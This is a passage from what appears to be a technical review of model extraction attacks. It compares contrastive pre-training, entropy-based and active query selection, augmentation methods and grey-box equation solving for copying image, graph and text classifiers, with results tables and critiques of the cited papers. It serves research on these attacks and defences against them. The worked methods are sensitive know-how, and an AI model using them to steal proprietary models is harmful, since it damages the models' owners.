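For their local experiments, Zhao and colleagues trained the targets themselves, using an older design called VGG13. On CIFAR-10, the attacker held the target's own training images, unlabelled. On STL-10, a collection of larger photographs, the target learned from 5,000 labelled images in ten classes, and the attacker held the collection's 100,000 unlabelled images. The copies had the following fidelity:

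| Dataset | Queries | Random sampling | Basic autoencoder | Denoising autoencoder | SimCLR | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 35.38% | 38.19% | 38.13% | 63.60% | 71.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 40.96% | 41.27% | 45.02% | 70.19% | 76.40% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 46.54% | 51.72% | 49.57% | 79.12% | 80.25% |
| STL-10 | 1,000 | 30.26% | 33.45% | 33.64% | 51.64% | 62.69% |
| STL-10 | 2,000 | 34.78% | 36.80% | 38.22% | 62.39% | 74.48% |
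| STL-10 | 4,000 | 41.25% | 42.63% | 46.00% | 71.85% | 81.94% |

With either contrastive method, 1,000 queries gave a better copy than 4,000 random queries without pre-training. The autoencoders never added more than about five points. On CIFAR-10, SimCLR nearly caught up with MoCo at 4,000 queries, while on STL-10 it stayed about ten points behind. On the commercial services, however, SimCLR usually did better than MoCo.

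The target's architecture made little difference. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, the best fidelity of the attack with SimCLR ranged from 78.5% to 79.8% across four target architectures.

Zhao and colleagues also used copies made with 2,000 queries to attack the targets. They altered each test image slightly, in the direction that most increased the copy's error, and counted how often the target misclassified it. With a change of 0.06 per pixel, the CIFAR-10 target misclassified about 83% of images altered using either the SimCLR or the MoCo copy, compared with 59% for the basic autoencoder and 51% for the denoising one. With a change of 0.15, the rates for all four copies were between 86% and 90%. On STL-10, the rates at 0.06 were about 32% for the contrastive methods and 20% for the autoencoders. A better copy mainly lets an attacker make smaller changes, which are harder for a person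 to notice.

### What the comparison isolates

The random-sampling attacker, as Zhao and colleagues describe it, does no pre-training. It picks pictures at random, sends them all at once and trains on the answers. The other four attackers pre-train, query in several rounds, and choose the pictures for which the substitute's predictions are least certain. Any of these differences could in principle explain the 36-point gap between random sampling and MoCo at 1,000 queries.

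The autoencoders are a partial control. They follow the same rounds and selection rule as MoCo, and at 1,000 queries they gained less than three points over random sampling on CIFAR-10. MoCo's lead of more than 33 points over them must therefore come from the contrastive training. Part of that lead may be indirect, because better features also improve the choice of queries. A run with MoCo's features and random queries would separate the two effects, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

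The comparison with rival attacks is less informative. Zhao and colleagues tested five earlier attacks and report gains in fidelity of up to 35%. They gave every attack the same substitute architecture and training settings "to ensure fairness", but do not mention pre-training the rivals' substitutes. One rival, the uncertainty attack by Pal and colleagues, already chooses pictures on which the substitute is unsure, so with the same pre-trained extractor it would be very close to Zhao and colleagues' own attack. The gains therefore show that adding pre-training helps, but are little evidence that the new attack chooses its queries any better. Rivals that started from a public network trained on ImageNet would have been a more demanding baseline.

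### How unrelated the STL-10 pictures are

Zhao and colleagues present STL-10 as the hard case. They write that its unlabelled images come from classes other than the target's ten and are "completely irrelevant to the victim training set". If so, the attacker could learn useful features from almost any photographs. It would also be surprising that, at 4,000 queries, the copy was slightly more faithful with STL-10 than with CIFAR-10, where the attacker had the target's own training images.

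The dataset's documentation describes a much closer pool. Stanford, which hosts the dataset, says the unlabelled images come from "a similar but different distribution". A fuller copy of the description at Academic Torrents lists bears, rabbits, trains and buses among the extra content "in addition to the ones in the labeled set", so the pool contains the target's ten classes as well as related ones. According to TensorFlow's catalogue entry, all the images, labelled and unlabelled, came from ImageNet. The creators included the unlabelled images so that researchers could build "a useful prior" from them before training on the few labelled ones, and the attack uses them in the same way.

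The pool mixes problem-domain data with images of related things, all from the same source as the target's training data. The experiment shows that contrastive pre-training can work without the target's own images. It doesn't show whether pre-training on unrelated images would help.

### Earlier attacks with unlabelled data

Zhao and colleagues describe their attack as the first to use prior knowledge. Jagielski and colleagues had used unlabelled proxy data in 2019. They tried two semi-supervised learning techniques, which train a network on labelled and unlabelled examples together.

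The first gives the substitute a second task, predicting how far a picture has been turned. The substitute receives each picture four times, rotated by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and a second classifier on top of the same extractor predicts the rotation. To detect that a dog is upside down, the extractor has to learn something about what dogs look like. The attacker always knows the correct rotation, so this training also works on pictures that were never sent to the target.

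Jagielski and colleagues tested the technique on a classifier with 193 million weights that its developers had trained on a billion Instagram images. The attacker had ImageNet's 1.3 million training images without labels and queried the classifier on a tenth of them. The rotation task raised top-5 fidelity from 86.36% to 88.16% for a 200-layer substitute, but by only half a percentage point for a 50-layer one.

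In the second technique, MixMatch, the substitute predicts labels for the pictures that the attacker hasn't queried. *Pareto-Secure Machine Learning (PSML)* (2023), which reuses the attack, summarises the steps. The substitute classifies several altered versions of an unlabelled picture, and the results are averaged and then sharpened into a more confident prediction. If two versions of a picture get 0.6 and 0.8 for "cat" rather than "dog", the average is 0.7. Sharpening by squaring then gives 0.7²/(0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.84, and the substitute trains towards that value. MixMatch also blends pairs of pictures, labelled and unlabelled, and blends their labels in the same proportions. This encourages the substitute's predictions to change gradually between known examples.

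In the CIFAR-10 test, Jagielski and colleagues' attacker held the same unlabelled images as Zhao and colleagues' attacker. The table sets the fidelity of the two attacks side by side, each with its own baseline:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, random sampling | – | 35.38% | 46.54% |
| Zhao and colleagues, MoCo | – | 71.75% | 80.25% |
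| Jagielski and colleagues, answers only | 53.61% | 73.96% | 87.37% |
| Jagielski and colleagues, MixMatch | 88.79% | 91.39% | 93.99% |

MixMatch made a better copy with 250 queries than MoCo did with 4,000. On house numbers, it reached 96.38% fidelity with 250 queries, compared with 79.48% for training on the answers alone. Jagielski and colleagues attribute these gains to "the prior MixMatch is able to build using the unlabeled data". Zhao and colleagues cite the Jagielski paper for a different experiment and do not include MixMatch among the five attacks they compare with their own.

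Zhao and colleagues' claim to be first therefore holds only in a narrower form. Jagielski and colleagues used unlabelled pictures while training on the target's answers. Zhao and colleagues trained on unlabelled data in a separate stage before collecting any answers, used the resulting features to pick the first queries, and tried the result on commercial services. A separate stage also lets the attacker reuse one feature extractor against several targets with similar inputs.

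The table also gives reason to doubt the size of the gain from pre-training. Jagielski and colleagues' attacker, trained only on 1,000 answers, did slightly better than Zhao and colleagues' attacker with MoCo, and more than twice as well as Zhao and colleagues' random-sampling attacker. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the targets and training set-ups differ. A less accurate target is also harder to copy faithfully, and Oliynyk and colleagues, who list both attacks in their survey, found no reported accuracy for Zhao and colleagues' target. But a difference of nearly 39 points between two plain baselines suggests that one of them was weak.

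The substitute itself is a likely cause. ResNet50 is designed for pictures 224 pixels wide and shrinks them 32-fold along each side. If Zhao and colleagues used it unchanged, it reduced each 32-pixel CIFAR-10 picture to a single cell before classifying it. Such a large, ill-fitting network is hard to train from scratch on 1,000 examples, so it has more to gain from pre-training than a network that suits the task. The small network that Oliynyk and colleagues trained from scratch reached 51.0% with 1,000 hard labels, while their best attack at that budget, which started from ImageNet weights, reached 84.23%.

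### When the pool comes from somewhere else

All of the CIFAR-10 results in the last table assume that the attacker holds the target's own training images. Lee, Han and Lee (2024), in *SwiftThief*, removed that assumption. They reran several attacks, including MixMatch and Zhao and colleagues' method, with ImageNet pictures as the only proxy data. The target and the substitute were both 18-layer networks, and the attacker bought 30,000 soft-label answers. The table gives the accuracy of the copies:

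| Target's task | Target | Random queries | MixMatch | Zhao and colleagues' method | SwiftThief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.46% | 56.12% | 71.26% | 73.68% | 79.73% |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 96.67% | 64.39% | 59.20% | 71.74% | 82.78% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 94.81% | 74.56% | 75.27% | 71.68% | 88.26% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 96.68% | 74.80% | 73.76% | 53.82% | 94.20% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.46% | 74.07% | 61.30% | 54.01% | 95.51% |

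Pre-training helped on satellite images and on CIFAR-10, whose classes are everyday objects like those in ImageNet. On the other three tasks, the pre-trained attack did worse than random queries without pre-training, by about 20 points for traffic signs and digits. The choice of queries alone can't explain this gap, because another attack that chose its queries actively, without pre-training, reached 82.16% on the digits. Features that separate dogs from lorries may be a poor starting point for telling a 3 from an 8.

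MixMatch also lost most of its advantage. On CIFAR-10 it reached 71.26% accuracy with 30,000 queries from ImageNet, whereas Jagielski and colleagues' attacker reached 87.98% with 250 queries from the target's training set. Training on the substitute's guesses about unlabelled pictures can harm the substitute if the guesses are wrong or the pictures don't belong to any of the target's classes. Lee and colleagues were testing these attacks as competitors to their own, so they had less reason to find good settings for them. But the reversals on digits and traffic signs are so large that tuning probably doesn't account for all of them.

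SwiftThief, their own attack, continues contrastive training during the attack instead of finishing it beforehand. It alternates between two steps. In the first, the extractor trains on 50,000 unqueried pictures, using pairs of altered views as before, and on the queried pictures, learning similar features for those to which the target gave similar and confident answers. In the second, the whole substitute learns to match the target's answers. These answers can therefore correct the features while the extractor is still learning them.

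Lee and colleagues also measured what each part contributed, averaged over the five tasks. Without any of the additions, the copies were 72.22% accurate. Contrastive training on the queried pictures raised this to 79.62%, and adding the unqueried pictures raised it to 85.46%. This last gain, about six points, is much smaller than the 30 or more points in Zhao and colleagues' tables. Unlabelled data should matter less when the attacker has 30,000 answers to learn from, and Lee and colleagues' baseline was also stronger.

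### Pre-training in newer attacks

An attacker copying a medical-imaging model has few images and little chance of getting the target's training images. In *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025) copied a classifier that detects gallbladder cancer in ultrasound images. Their attacker had 15,800 frames from public ultrasound videos, queried the target for hard labels on 5,000 of them, and used the rest only after the queries were over.

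The attack first trains an ordinary copy, the anchor, on the answers. It then trains a second copy on both the answers and the unqueried frames, using soft labels from the anchor and a third network for the unqueried frames. The third network's weights are a slow moving average of the second copy's weights, computed with the same formula as MoCo's key encoder. To limit the harm from wrong labels, the attack ignores frames on which the anchor is less than 95% confident.

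With randomly chosen queries and a ResNet50 substitute, the unqueried frames raised fidelity from 71.31% to 74.59%. FixMatch, a standard semi-supervised method, lowered it to 66.39%. When the attacker chose queries for variety, the unqueried frames raised fidelity from 68.85% to 80.33%. All the percentages are multiples of 1/122, so the test set evidently held 122 images. The first gain is therefore four images and the last is fourteen. Fidelity also rose by between one and six images with each of three other substitute architectures. This makes the improvement less likely to be an accident, but its size is very uncertain.

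Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, do all of their unlabelled training before the first query, as Zhao and colleagues do. Their targets classify the nodes of a network, such as researchers linked by joint papers. The attacker holds unlabelled data from the same dataset as the target's training data, obtains a feature extractor without contacting the target, and uses the features to sort the nodes into as many groups as there are queries. The attacker then uses one query per group to get a hard label and trains a small classifier on these labels. Against one model of a network of physicists, 100 queries produced a copy with 91% accuracy. Podhajski and colleagues estimate that the best earlier attack needs about 5,000 queries for a similar result, and that attack also needed the target's internal features.

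Learning from unlabelled data explains only part of this saving. Podhajski and colleagues distinguish two settings. When the model works on a single fixed graph that is fully visible during training, self-supervised pre-training helps a great deal. In earlier work that they cite, it raised accuracy on the citation network Cora from 69.3%, with a randomly weighted extractor, to 82.3%. When the model has to handle nodes it has never seen, random weights do almost as well. The cited figures for the physicists' network are 93.7% with random weights and 95.7% with pre-training.

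Random weights can work because a graph network combines each node's data with its neighbours' data, whatever the weights are, and linked nodes often belong to the same class. Podhajski and colleagues therefore skip pre-training in the second setting and use a random extractor. The attacker's advantage there comes from the network's public design and from the choice of which nodes to query.

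## Choosing which inputs to send

Zhao and colleagues' attacker, like Podhajski and colleagues', uses the feature extractor to choose queries, but sends the pictures for which the substitute's predictions are least certain.

### Ranking by entropy

The attack splits the query budget evenly across rounds, so 1,000 queries over ten rounds would allow 100 pictures per round. In each round, the attacker runs the current substitute on every unqueried picture in the pool and sends the target the 100 pictures whose predictions have the highest entropy. The attacker retrains the substitute on all the answers so far before the next round. Choosing the pictures uses no queries, because the substitute runs on the attacker's own computer.

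Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads over the classes. For K classes with probabilities p₁ to p_K, it is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_K ln p_K).

Suppose the substitute gives one picture the probabilities (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) and another (0.90, 0.05, 0.05). The first has an entropy of 0.3668 + 0.3659 + 0.3659 ≈ 1.099, almost exactly the maximum for three classes, ln 3. The second has an entropy of 0.0948 + 0.1498 + 0.1498 ≈ 0.394. The attacker sends the first picture because the target's answer for the second would probably confirm what the substitute already predicts, so training on it would change little.

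A picture can have high entropy without being near a border between two classes. With five classes, a prediction of (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0) is exactly on a border and has an entropy of 0.69. A prediction of (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has an entropy of 1.23, so the attacker sends its picture first, even though the substitute gives one class a much higher probability than the rest. A picture that belongs to none of the target's classes can also have high entropy, which matters when the pool comes from a different source than the target's training data.

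The rule also scores each picture separately. If the pool contains twenty nearly identical photographs of a ship from an odd angle, all twenty may reach the top 100, and nineteen of the answers will add almost nothing.

### The first round

When the attacker chooses the first batch, the extractor is already trained, but the classifier on top of it still has random weights. The classifier has not been trained on any labels, so it is unclear what its uncertainty can measure.

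In the earlier example, the extractor places roses near (1, 5) and daisies near (5, 1). With two classes, entropy is highest when their scores are equal and falls as the gap between them grows. Suppose the random weights make this gap 0.1 times the first feature minus 0.1 times the second. The gap is then −0.4 for a typical rose, 0.4 for a typical daisy and 0 for a photograph halfway between them, at (3, 3), so the halfway photograph sensibly goes first. But if the random weight on the second feature is −0.02 instead, the gaps are 0 for the rose, 0.24 for the halfway photograph and 0.48 for the daisy. Typical roses now go first, only because of the random weights.

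Halving both features halves the gap, so pictures that produce weak features tend to look uncertain whatever the random weights are. First-round entropy therefore depends on the pre-trained features, but it can't show whether a picture lies between two of the target's classes.

Zhao and colleagues explain the first round differently. They argue that pre-training moves dissimilar pictures apart, and that this "automatic clustering mechanism" reveals the uncertain ones. In their account, prior knowledge determines the first queries, and the target's answers gradually replace it as they accumulate. This fits the later rounds, when the classifier has learned from real answers. But for it to explain the first round, the algorithm would have to form clusters, and it instead computes entropy from the untrained classifier. Zhao and colleagues propose clustering the pictures and looking for those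 at the edges of clusters as future work.

The first batch was not compared with a random one, so its value is unknown. A random batch would at least be representative of the pool, but any harm from a poor first batch is probably small, since it wastes only a tenth of the budget in a ten-round attack.

### What choosing can save in theory

Active learning is the established machine-learning problem of choosing which examples to label. Labels usually come from people and are expensive, so the learner tries to request only the most useful ones. In model extraction, the target model supplies the labels instead of a person. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018) formalised this connection in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*.

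Choosing queries can greatly reduce the number an attacker needs. In the simplest case, a classifier takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs "no" below some threshold and "yes" above it, and an attacker wants to find the threshold to within 0.001. Random queries show only that the threshold lies between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes", and it takes on the order of 1,000 of them to make that gap narrow enough. An attacker who chooses each query can start with 0.5. If the output is "yes", the threshold is below 0.5, and the next query is 0.25. Each query halves the remaining range, so ten are enough, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. In general, finding the threshold to within ε takes about 1/ε random queries or about log₂(1/ε) chosen ones. For an error of one in a million, that is about a million random queries or twenty chosen ones.

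A similar reduction in queries is possible when a flat boundary divides a d-dimensional space. Extracting the classifier takes roughly d/ε random queries, but only about 2d log(1/ε) chosen queries with one algorithm that Chandrasekaran and colleagues discuss. In their tests, most such classifiers cost $0.09 in Amazon queries to extract, or 900 queries at the price they list.

They show that, in general, an active-learning algorithm that makes up its own inputs is also an extraction attack. If the algorithm reaches a given error with q labels, an attacker can run it against the target and reach the same error with q queries. The attacker doesn't need to know what the training data look like. Another branch of active learning assumes that the learner picks from examples drawn from the real distribution, which an attacker with in-distribution data can do.

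The attacker in this theory still knows in advance which family of models the target belongs to. Binary search works because the attacker knows there is exactly one threshold. If the answer could switch between "yes" and "no" fifty times, ten queries would miss most of the switches. The attacker has no guarantee that a deep network's borders are as simple as a single threshold.

For models with curved borders, Chandrasekaran and colleagues used a more practical rule. They generated many random points, scored them with the current copy, and sent only the one closest to the copy's border. Tramèr and colleagues had searched for border points by querying repeatedly along a line, which took several queries per point. The new rule made extraction 5 to 224 times more efficient for kernel support vector machines. Zhao and colleagues' attack works the same way, but it uses entropy as the score and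 real pictures instead of random points.

Shafran and colleagues use the connection between extraction and active learning to dispute some of the claims about extraction. If the two problems are equivalent, an attack that copies a large network with very few queries should also be a breakthrough in active learning. Yet work on active learning reports much smaller savings on comparable tasks. Shafran and colleagues conclude that the apparent "free lunch" comes mostly from the data that researchers give the attacker. The equivalence isn't exact, since a target can return full probabilities while a human labeller usually names one class. But that difference is also in what the attacker receives rather than in how it chooses queries.

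### Choosing from a pool

The simplest rule is to choose at random. Correia-Silva and colleagues did this in *Copycat CNN* (2018), using ordinary pictures that need not be related to the target's task. Because the inputs aren't selected, the method needs many of them. According to Oliynyk and colleagues' survey, it took 3.4 million queries with unrelated pictures to reach 94.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with the target's 95.3%.

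*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to repeat. The attacker has a public collection of pictures sorted into categories, and the attack learns which categories are worth querying. One reward is the substitute's error on the picture just sent, because a large error means the picture exposed something the substitute had not learned.

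Suppose there are two categories, birds and furniture, and the attack starts by picking each half of the time. It sends a bird and receives a reward of 0.9, compared with an average so far of 0.5. The update multiplies the surplus of 0.4 by the probability of having picked the other category, 0.5. With a step size of 1, this raises the preference for birds from 0 to 0.2 and lowers that for furniture to −0.2. The probability of picking birds next is then

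e^0.2 / (e^0.2 + e^−0.2) ≈ 0.60.

Categories are a coarse guide, because a category may contain both useful and useless pictures. But the attacker doesn't have to score the whole pool or know what the target's classes mean. Orekondy and colleagues found that random pictures from another distribution were enough to make a good copy, and they claim only that reinforcement learning saves queries "in certain settings". Researchers still use the method as a standard attack, for example in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026).

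*ActiveThief* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) applies active learning to unlabelled public data. The attacker also works in rounds, starting with a random batch. Of the selection rules tested, the one that worked best on images has two steps, as Oliynyk and colleagues describe it. The first finds pictures close to the substitute's border by calculating how small a change would switch its answer. The second, called k-centre, selects from these the pictures that differ most from those already queried and from one another.

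The second step removes the duplicates that entropy ranking lets through. Suppose each picture has one feature and the attacker has already queried a picture at 0. The candidates are at 1, 5, 5.1 and 9. The attack first sends the picture at 9 because it is furthest from 0. It then sends the picture at 5, which is 4 away from its nearest queried neighbour. The picture at 5.1 is now only 0.1 from a queried picture, so the attack sends the one at 1 before it.

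### Making new pictures near the border

An attacker can also alter the pictures in the pool. Papernot and colleagues introduced the best-known method, Jacobian augmentation, in 2017 for an attacker with only a few real examples. It is named after the table of derivatives that shows how each of a network's outputs changes with each input. For each picture, the attacker computes how the substitute's score for the class the target assigned changes with each pixel, then moves each pixel a small step according to the sign of its derivative. If the score rises with the first pixel and falls with the second, a step of 0.1 turns (0.5, 0.5) into (0.6, 0.4). The attacker sends the altered pictures to the target, adds them and their labels to the training set, and retrains the substitute. Each round doubles the collection, so 100 starting pictures become 6,400 after six rounds.

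The new pictures follow the directions in which the substitute's output changes fastest, so the target's answers help correct the substitute's borders there. But they are all made from the same few originals, and a hundred photographs can't cover everything a large classifier recognises. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) says the method works only on small datasets. *D-ADD* (2025) adds that the copies are much less accurate than those from other attacks, because the method approximates the target's borders to help an attacker fool the target, not to make a useful classifier.

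Yu, Yang and colleagues, in *CloudLeak* (2020), place their queries near the border more deliberately. They were concerned that ordinary uncertainty sampling selects pictures that are too similar, and altered pictures were their way of adding variety. Their method, FeatureFool, starts with a source picture and a guide picture from another class. It looks for a small change that makes the source's features resemble the guide's, while a person would still see the original picture. The attack minimises the size of the change plus a weighted penalty,

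max(D_guide − D_source + M, 0),

where D_guide and D_source are the distances from the altered picture's features to those of the guide and the source, and M is a margin. With a margin of 0.5, an altered picture at distance 4 from the guide and 1 from the source has a penalty of 3.5. At distances of 2 and 3, the penalty is zero. From the results, the attacker sends the pictures for which the classifier's top probability is lowest.

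Yu and colleagues justify this with a simple case. If two classes meet at a flat border in a space with p dimensions, p points on the border are generally enough to determine it exactly, just as two points determine a line in a plane. Random points show only which side of the border they are on, so the attacker needs many more of them. The argument requires points on the target's border, but the attacker can only calculate points on the substitute's. The two borders may be far apart in the early rounds, when saving queries matters most. The attack also starts from networks pre-trained on ImageNet or on faces and retrains only the last layers, so the choice of queries doesn't fully explain its low query counts on commercial services.

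### How much selection adds when the data are good

Measuring the effect of selection requires keeping the substitute and the pool the same and changing only the queries, as Oliynyk and colleagues did in *Attackers Can Do Better*. They compared random queries with a slightly modified version of Pal and colleagues' two-step rule, an augmentation method, and a combination of the rule and the augmentation. The substitute was always an 18-layer network pre-trained on ImageNet, so pre-training can't explain the differences.

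The table shows how many percentage points of fidelity the optimised attacks gained over random queries, for the 34-layer target trained from scratch:

| Queries | Original data | Problem-domain data (CINIC-10) | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +1.7 | +0.5 | +1.9 |
| 5,000 | +0.7 | +0.8 | +4.7 |
| 10,000 | +0.9 | +1.3 | +5.2 |
| 20,000 | +0.5 | +1.2 | +2.6 |

For generated pictures, each figure is the best result from the three methods at that budget, and the same is probably true of the other columns. The gains are therefore larger than an attacker who had to choose one method in advance could expect. The test set has 10,000 images, so each score has a sampling error of about 0.3 points, and gains of half a point may be chance.

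Where fidelity is rising slowly, even small gains can save a fair number of queries. By straight-line interpolation, 10,000 optimised queries matched the fidelity of about 14,500 random ones with CINIC-10 and 16,600 with original data. But the choice of pool mattered much more. With 10,000 random queries, replacing CINIC-10 with original data raised fidelity by 6.3 points, about five times the gain from optimising queries within CINIC-10.

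Selection was most useful for the generated pictures, the weakest of the three pools. Sending 10,000 chosen pictures from this pool produced a better copy than sending all 45,000. This is probably because generated pictures are less varied than real photographs, so a random batch of them wastes more queries on near-repeats.

Across all three targets, active learning with generated pictures raised fidelity by between 1.2 and 5.2 points at budgets of 10,000 and 20,000 queries. At 1,000 and 5,000 queries, it lowered fidelity in three of six cases. Oliynyk and colleagues suggest that a substitute trained on a very small first batch can't yet be used to identify valuable pictures, and they conclude that optimisation is worthwhile from about 10,000 queries. That conclusion is based on the results for generated pictures, whereas with original data the largest gain in the table is at 1,000 queries.

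Augmentation did worse. In Oliynyk and colleagues' version, half of each new batch consists of random pictures and the other half of copies altered just enough to change the substitute's answer. With generated pictures, this lowered fidelity in 9 of 15 cases, by up to 3.8 points. The alterations were probably too small. When Oliynyk and colleagues used the same kind of alteration to try to make the target give wrong answers, it succeeded at most 16% of the time. If the target gives the same answer for an altered copy as for the original, the second query adds little information.

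Zhao and colleagues' experiments change selection and pre-training together, but these results help to separate the two effects. At Zhao and colleagues' budgets of 1,000 to 4,000 queries, Oliynyk and colleagues' figures for original data suggest that selection adds a point or two. This estimate may not carry over exactly, because Zhao and colleagues used a different selection rule and a different substitute. But the difference between random sampling and MoCo is 36 points, so pre-training probably accounts for nearly all of it. In Raj and colleagues' medical test, choosing queries for variety slightly lowered fidelity when the attack learned only from the answers.

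Choosing queries helps more when the pool is unrelated to the target's task. When Lee and colleagues copied a digit classifier with ImageNet pictures, an attack that chose its queries beat random queries by about eight points, with no pre-training in either case. But good selection doesn't make up for a poor pool. In figures that Oliynyk and colleagues collected, Pal and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10 with unrelated pictures and hard labels reached 64.2% fidelity with 10,000 queries and 81.6% with 100,000. Oliynyk and colleagues' own attacker, with a pre-trained substitute, slightly exceeded 81.6% with 1,000 random pictures from the original data.

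## Knowing the architecture or the pre-trained weights

An attacker may know only the name of the target model's architecture, such as ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer design, or may also know which public weights the owner started from. An attacker who knows the exact layout (the number of layers, the number of units in each, and the function the units apply) can try to calculate the target's weights instead of training a copy.

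### The name of the architecture

Matching the target's architecture hardly helps a copy trained on the target's answers. Zhao and colleagues' ResNet50 substitute copied a ResNet50 target only 0.3 to 1.3 points more faithfully than it copied targets with three other architectures.

Oliynyk and colleagues ran the cleaner test, which keeps the target fixed and changes the substitute. Their small substitute, SimpleNet, started from random weights, and the other two started from ImageNet weights. The table gives the fidelity of copies made with the target's own training images:

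| Target | Queries | SimpleNet copy | ResNet-18 copy | ResNet-34 copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 1,000 | 50.4% | 81.3% | 80.0% |
| SimpleNet | 45,000 | 90.6% | 91.7% | 92.0% |
| ResNet-34, from scratch | 1,000 | 51.0% | 82.5% | 78.7% |
| ResNet-34, from scratch | 45,000 | 91.4% | 93.4% | 93.5% |
| ResNet-34, pre-trained | 1,000 | 48.2% | 82.7% | 81.8% |
| ResNet-34, pre-trained | 45,000 | 90.3% | 95.4% | 96.8% |

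With 1,000 queries, the 18-layer copy did better than the 34-layer copy against both ResNet-34 targets, even though the 34-layer copy had the same architecture as the targets. Against the target trained from scratch, the 34-layer copy equalled it only at 20,000 queries. For the SimpleNet target, the least faithful copy was another SimpleNet, mostly because that copy had no pre-training.

Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that the substitute model should suit the attacker's data, regardless of the target's architecture. A larger network needs more answers from the target, or more varied images, before its extra capacity is useful. The 34-layer copy usually did better than the 18-layer one on CINIC-10, which is harder than CIFAR-10, but the 18-layer copy did better on the simpler generated images at 1,000 and 5,000 queries.

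Copying a model with an architecture from the same family may improve fidelity more than accuracy. In *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models*, Xu, Qian and colleagues (2025) copied a large model of linked data, such as papers that cite one another. The service returned the model's internal features instead of labels, and the attacker used the same public text encoder as the target. A smaller network from the target's family had the highest fidelity on five of seven test datasets, but one from a different family was more accurate on five of the seven. On the citation network Cora, the same-family copy was 57.7% accurate and the other 68.5%, compared with the target's 64.9%. The same-family copy was almost four times as large as the other, so its higher fidelity may not be due to the family alone.

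### Whether the target started from public weights

An attacker who trains a copy from scratch does worse against a target made by transfer learning, which means starting from a network already trained on another task. With 45,000 of the original images, Oliynyk and colleagues' SimpleNet copy agreed with the ResNet-34 trained from scratch on 91.4% of test images and with the pre-trained one on 90.3%, although the pre-trained target was more accurate and should have been easier to copy.

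The difference was much larger with generated pictures. The table gives the fidelity of SimpleNet copies trained from scratch and of pre-trained ResNet-18 copies against the two ResNet-34 targets:

| Queries | SimpleNet copy, target from scratch | SimpleNet copy, pre-trained target | ResNet-18 copy, target from scratch | ResNet-18 copy, pre-trained target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24.6% | 23.6% | 66.3% | 67.1% |
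| 5,000 | 37.8% | 35.0% | 69.5% | 72.1% |
| 10,000 | 43.5% | 38.3% | 73.4% | 70.6% |
| 20,000 | 54.8% | 45.0% | 76.2% | 69.2% |
| 45,000 | 68.3% | 51.0% | 77.3% | 74.0% |

At 45,000 queries, the SimpleNet copy was 17 points less faithful to the pre-trained target. Oliynyk and colleagues advise attackers to follow the target's training strategy. The ResNet-18 substitute did so, but the pre-trained target was still harder for it to copy. At 20,000 queries, the gap was 10 points for SimpleNet and 7 for ResNet-18, so the mismatch in training strategy explains only a small part of SimpleNet's gap. It could explain most of the 17-point gap at 45,000 queries.

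Another reason may be that the pre-trained target's answers are less informative. It gave the intended class for 96.8% of held-out generated pictures, compared with 91.4% for the target trained from scratch. When the target labels a picture made from the prompt "cat photo" as "cat", the attacker learns nothing new. The attacker learns more about the class borders of a target that makes more mistakes on such pictures.

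A copy that starts from the same pre-trained weights as its target may also repeat more of the target's mistakes. Of 10,000 test images, the pre-trained ResNet-34 target got 286 wrong, and a pre-trained ResNet-34 copy gave the same wrong answer on 147 of them (51%). The target trained from scratch got 639 wrong, and its pre-trained copy repeated 135 of those errors (21%). Oliynyk and colleagues suspect that the common training strategy explains the overlap. Another possible explanation is that the more accurate target's few mistakes are on ambiguous images that most networks misclassify in the same way.

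### Solving for the last layer

Knowing exactly which public weights the target uses can be far more useful than knowing only that it uses public weights. Many text classifiers consist of a public encoder, which turns text into a list of numbers, and a single private layer that turns those numbers into class scores. In *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021) call an attacker "grey-box" if they know the encoder but not the private layer.

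If the owner froze the encoder, training changed only the last layer. The attacker can then run any text through their own copy of the encoder to get the private layer's exact input, and the service's answer gives its output. The equation-solving attack on logistic regression therefore works here too, with the encoder's output in place of the raw input. If the encoder produces d numbers, each class has d weights and a constant, so d + 1 answers are generally enough to recover them.

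Take an encoder that produces two numbers per sentence, and a service that returns a raw score for "favourable". The attacker's three sentences encode to (1, 1), (3, 1) and (2, 4), and the service returns 1.5, 5.5 and 0.5. With weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant b, the equations are

w₁ + w₂ + b = 1.5
3w₁ + w₂ + b = 5.5
2w₁ + 4w₂ + b = 0.5.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 2w₁ = 4, so w₁ is 2. Subtracting the first from the third gives w₁ + 3w₂ = −1, so w₂ is −1, and b is then 0.5. If the service returns scores for several classes, the same three queries are enough for all of them.

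The attacker only needs to know the encoded values, not choose them. Earlier methods recover one weight at a time by changing one number going into the layer, which would require finding a sentence that encodes to each desired set of numbers. Here almost any three sentences will do, as long as their encodings are not on a single line. With (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), the equations would reveal only w₁ + w₂ and b. Points nearly on a line magnify rounding errors, so Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues collect extra answers and compute the best fit.

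Most services return probabilities instead of raw scores, but the attacker can use logarithms to recover the difference between two classes' scores, as with logistic regression. The attacker can then set all the weights of one class to zero and solve for the other classes' weights relative to it. The resulting weights may differ from the target's, but they always produce the same probabilities.

### When the owner has changed the encoder

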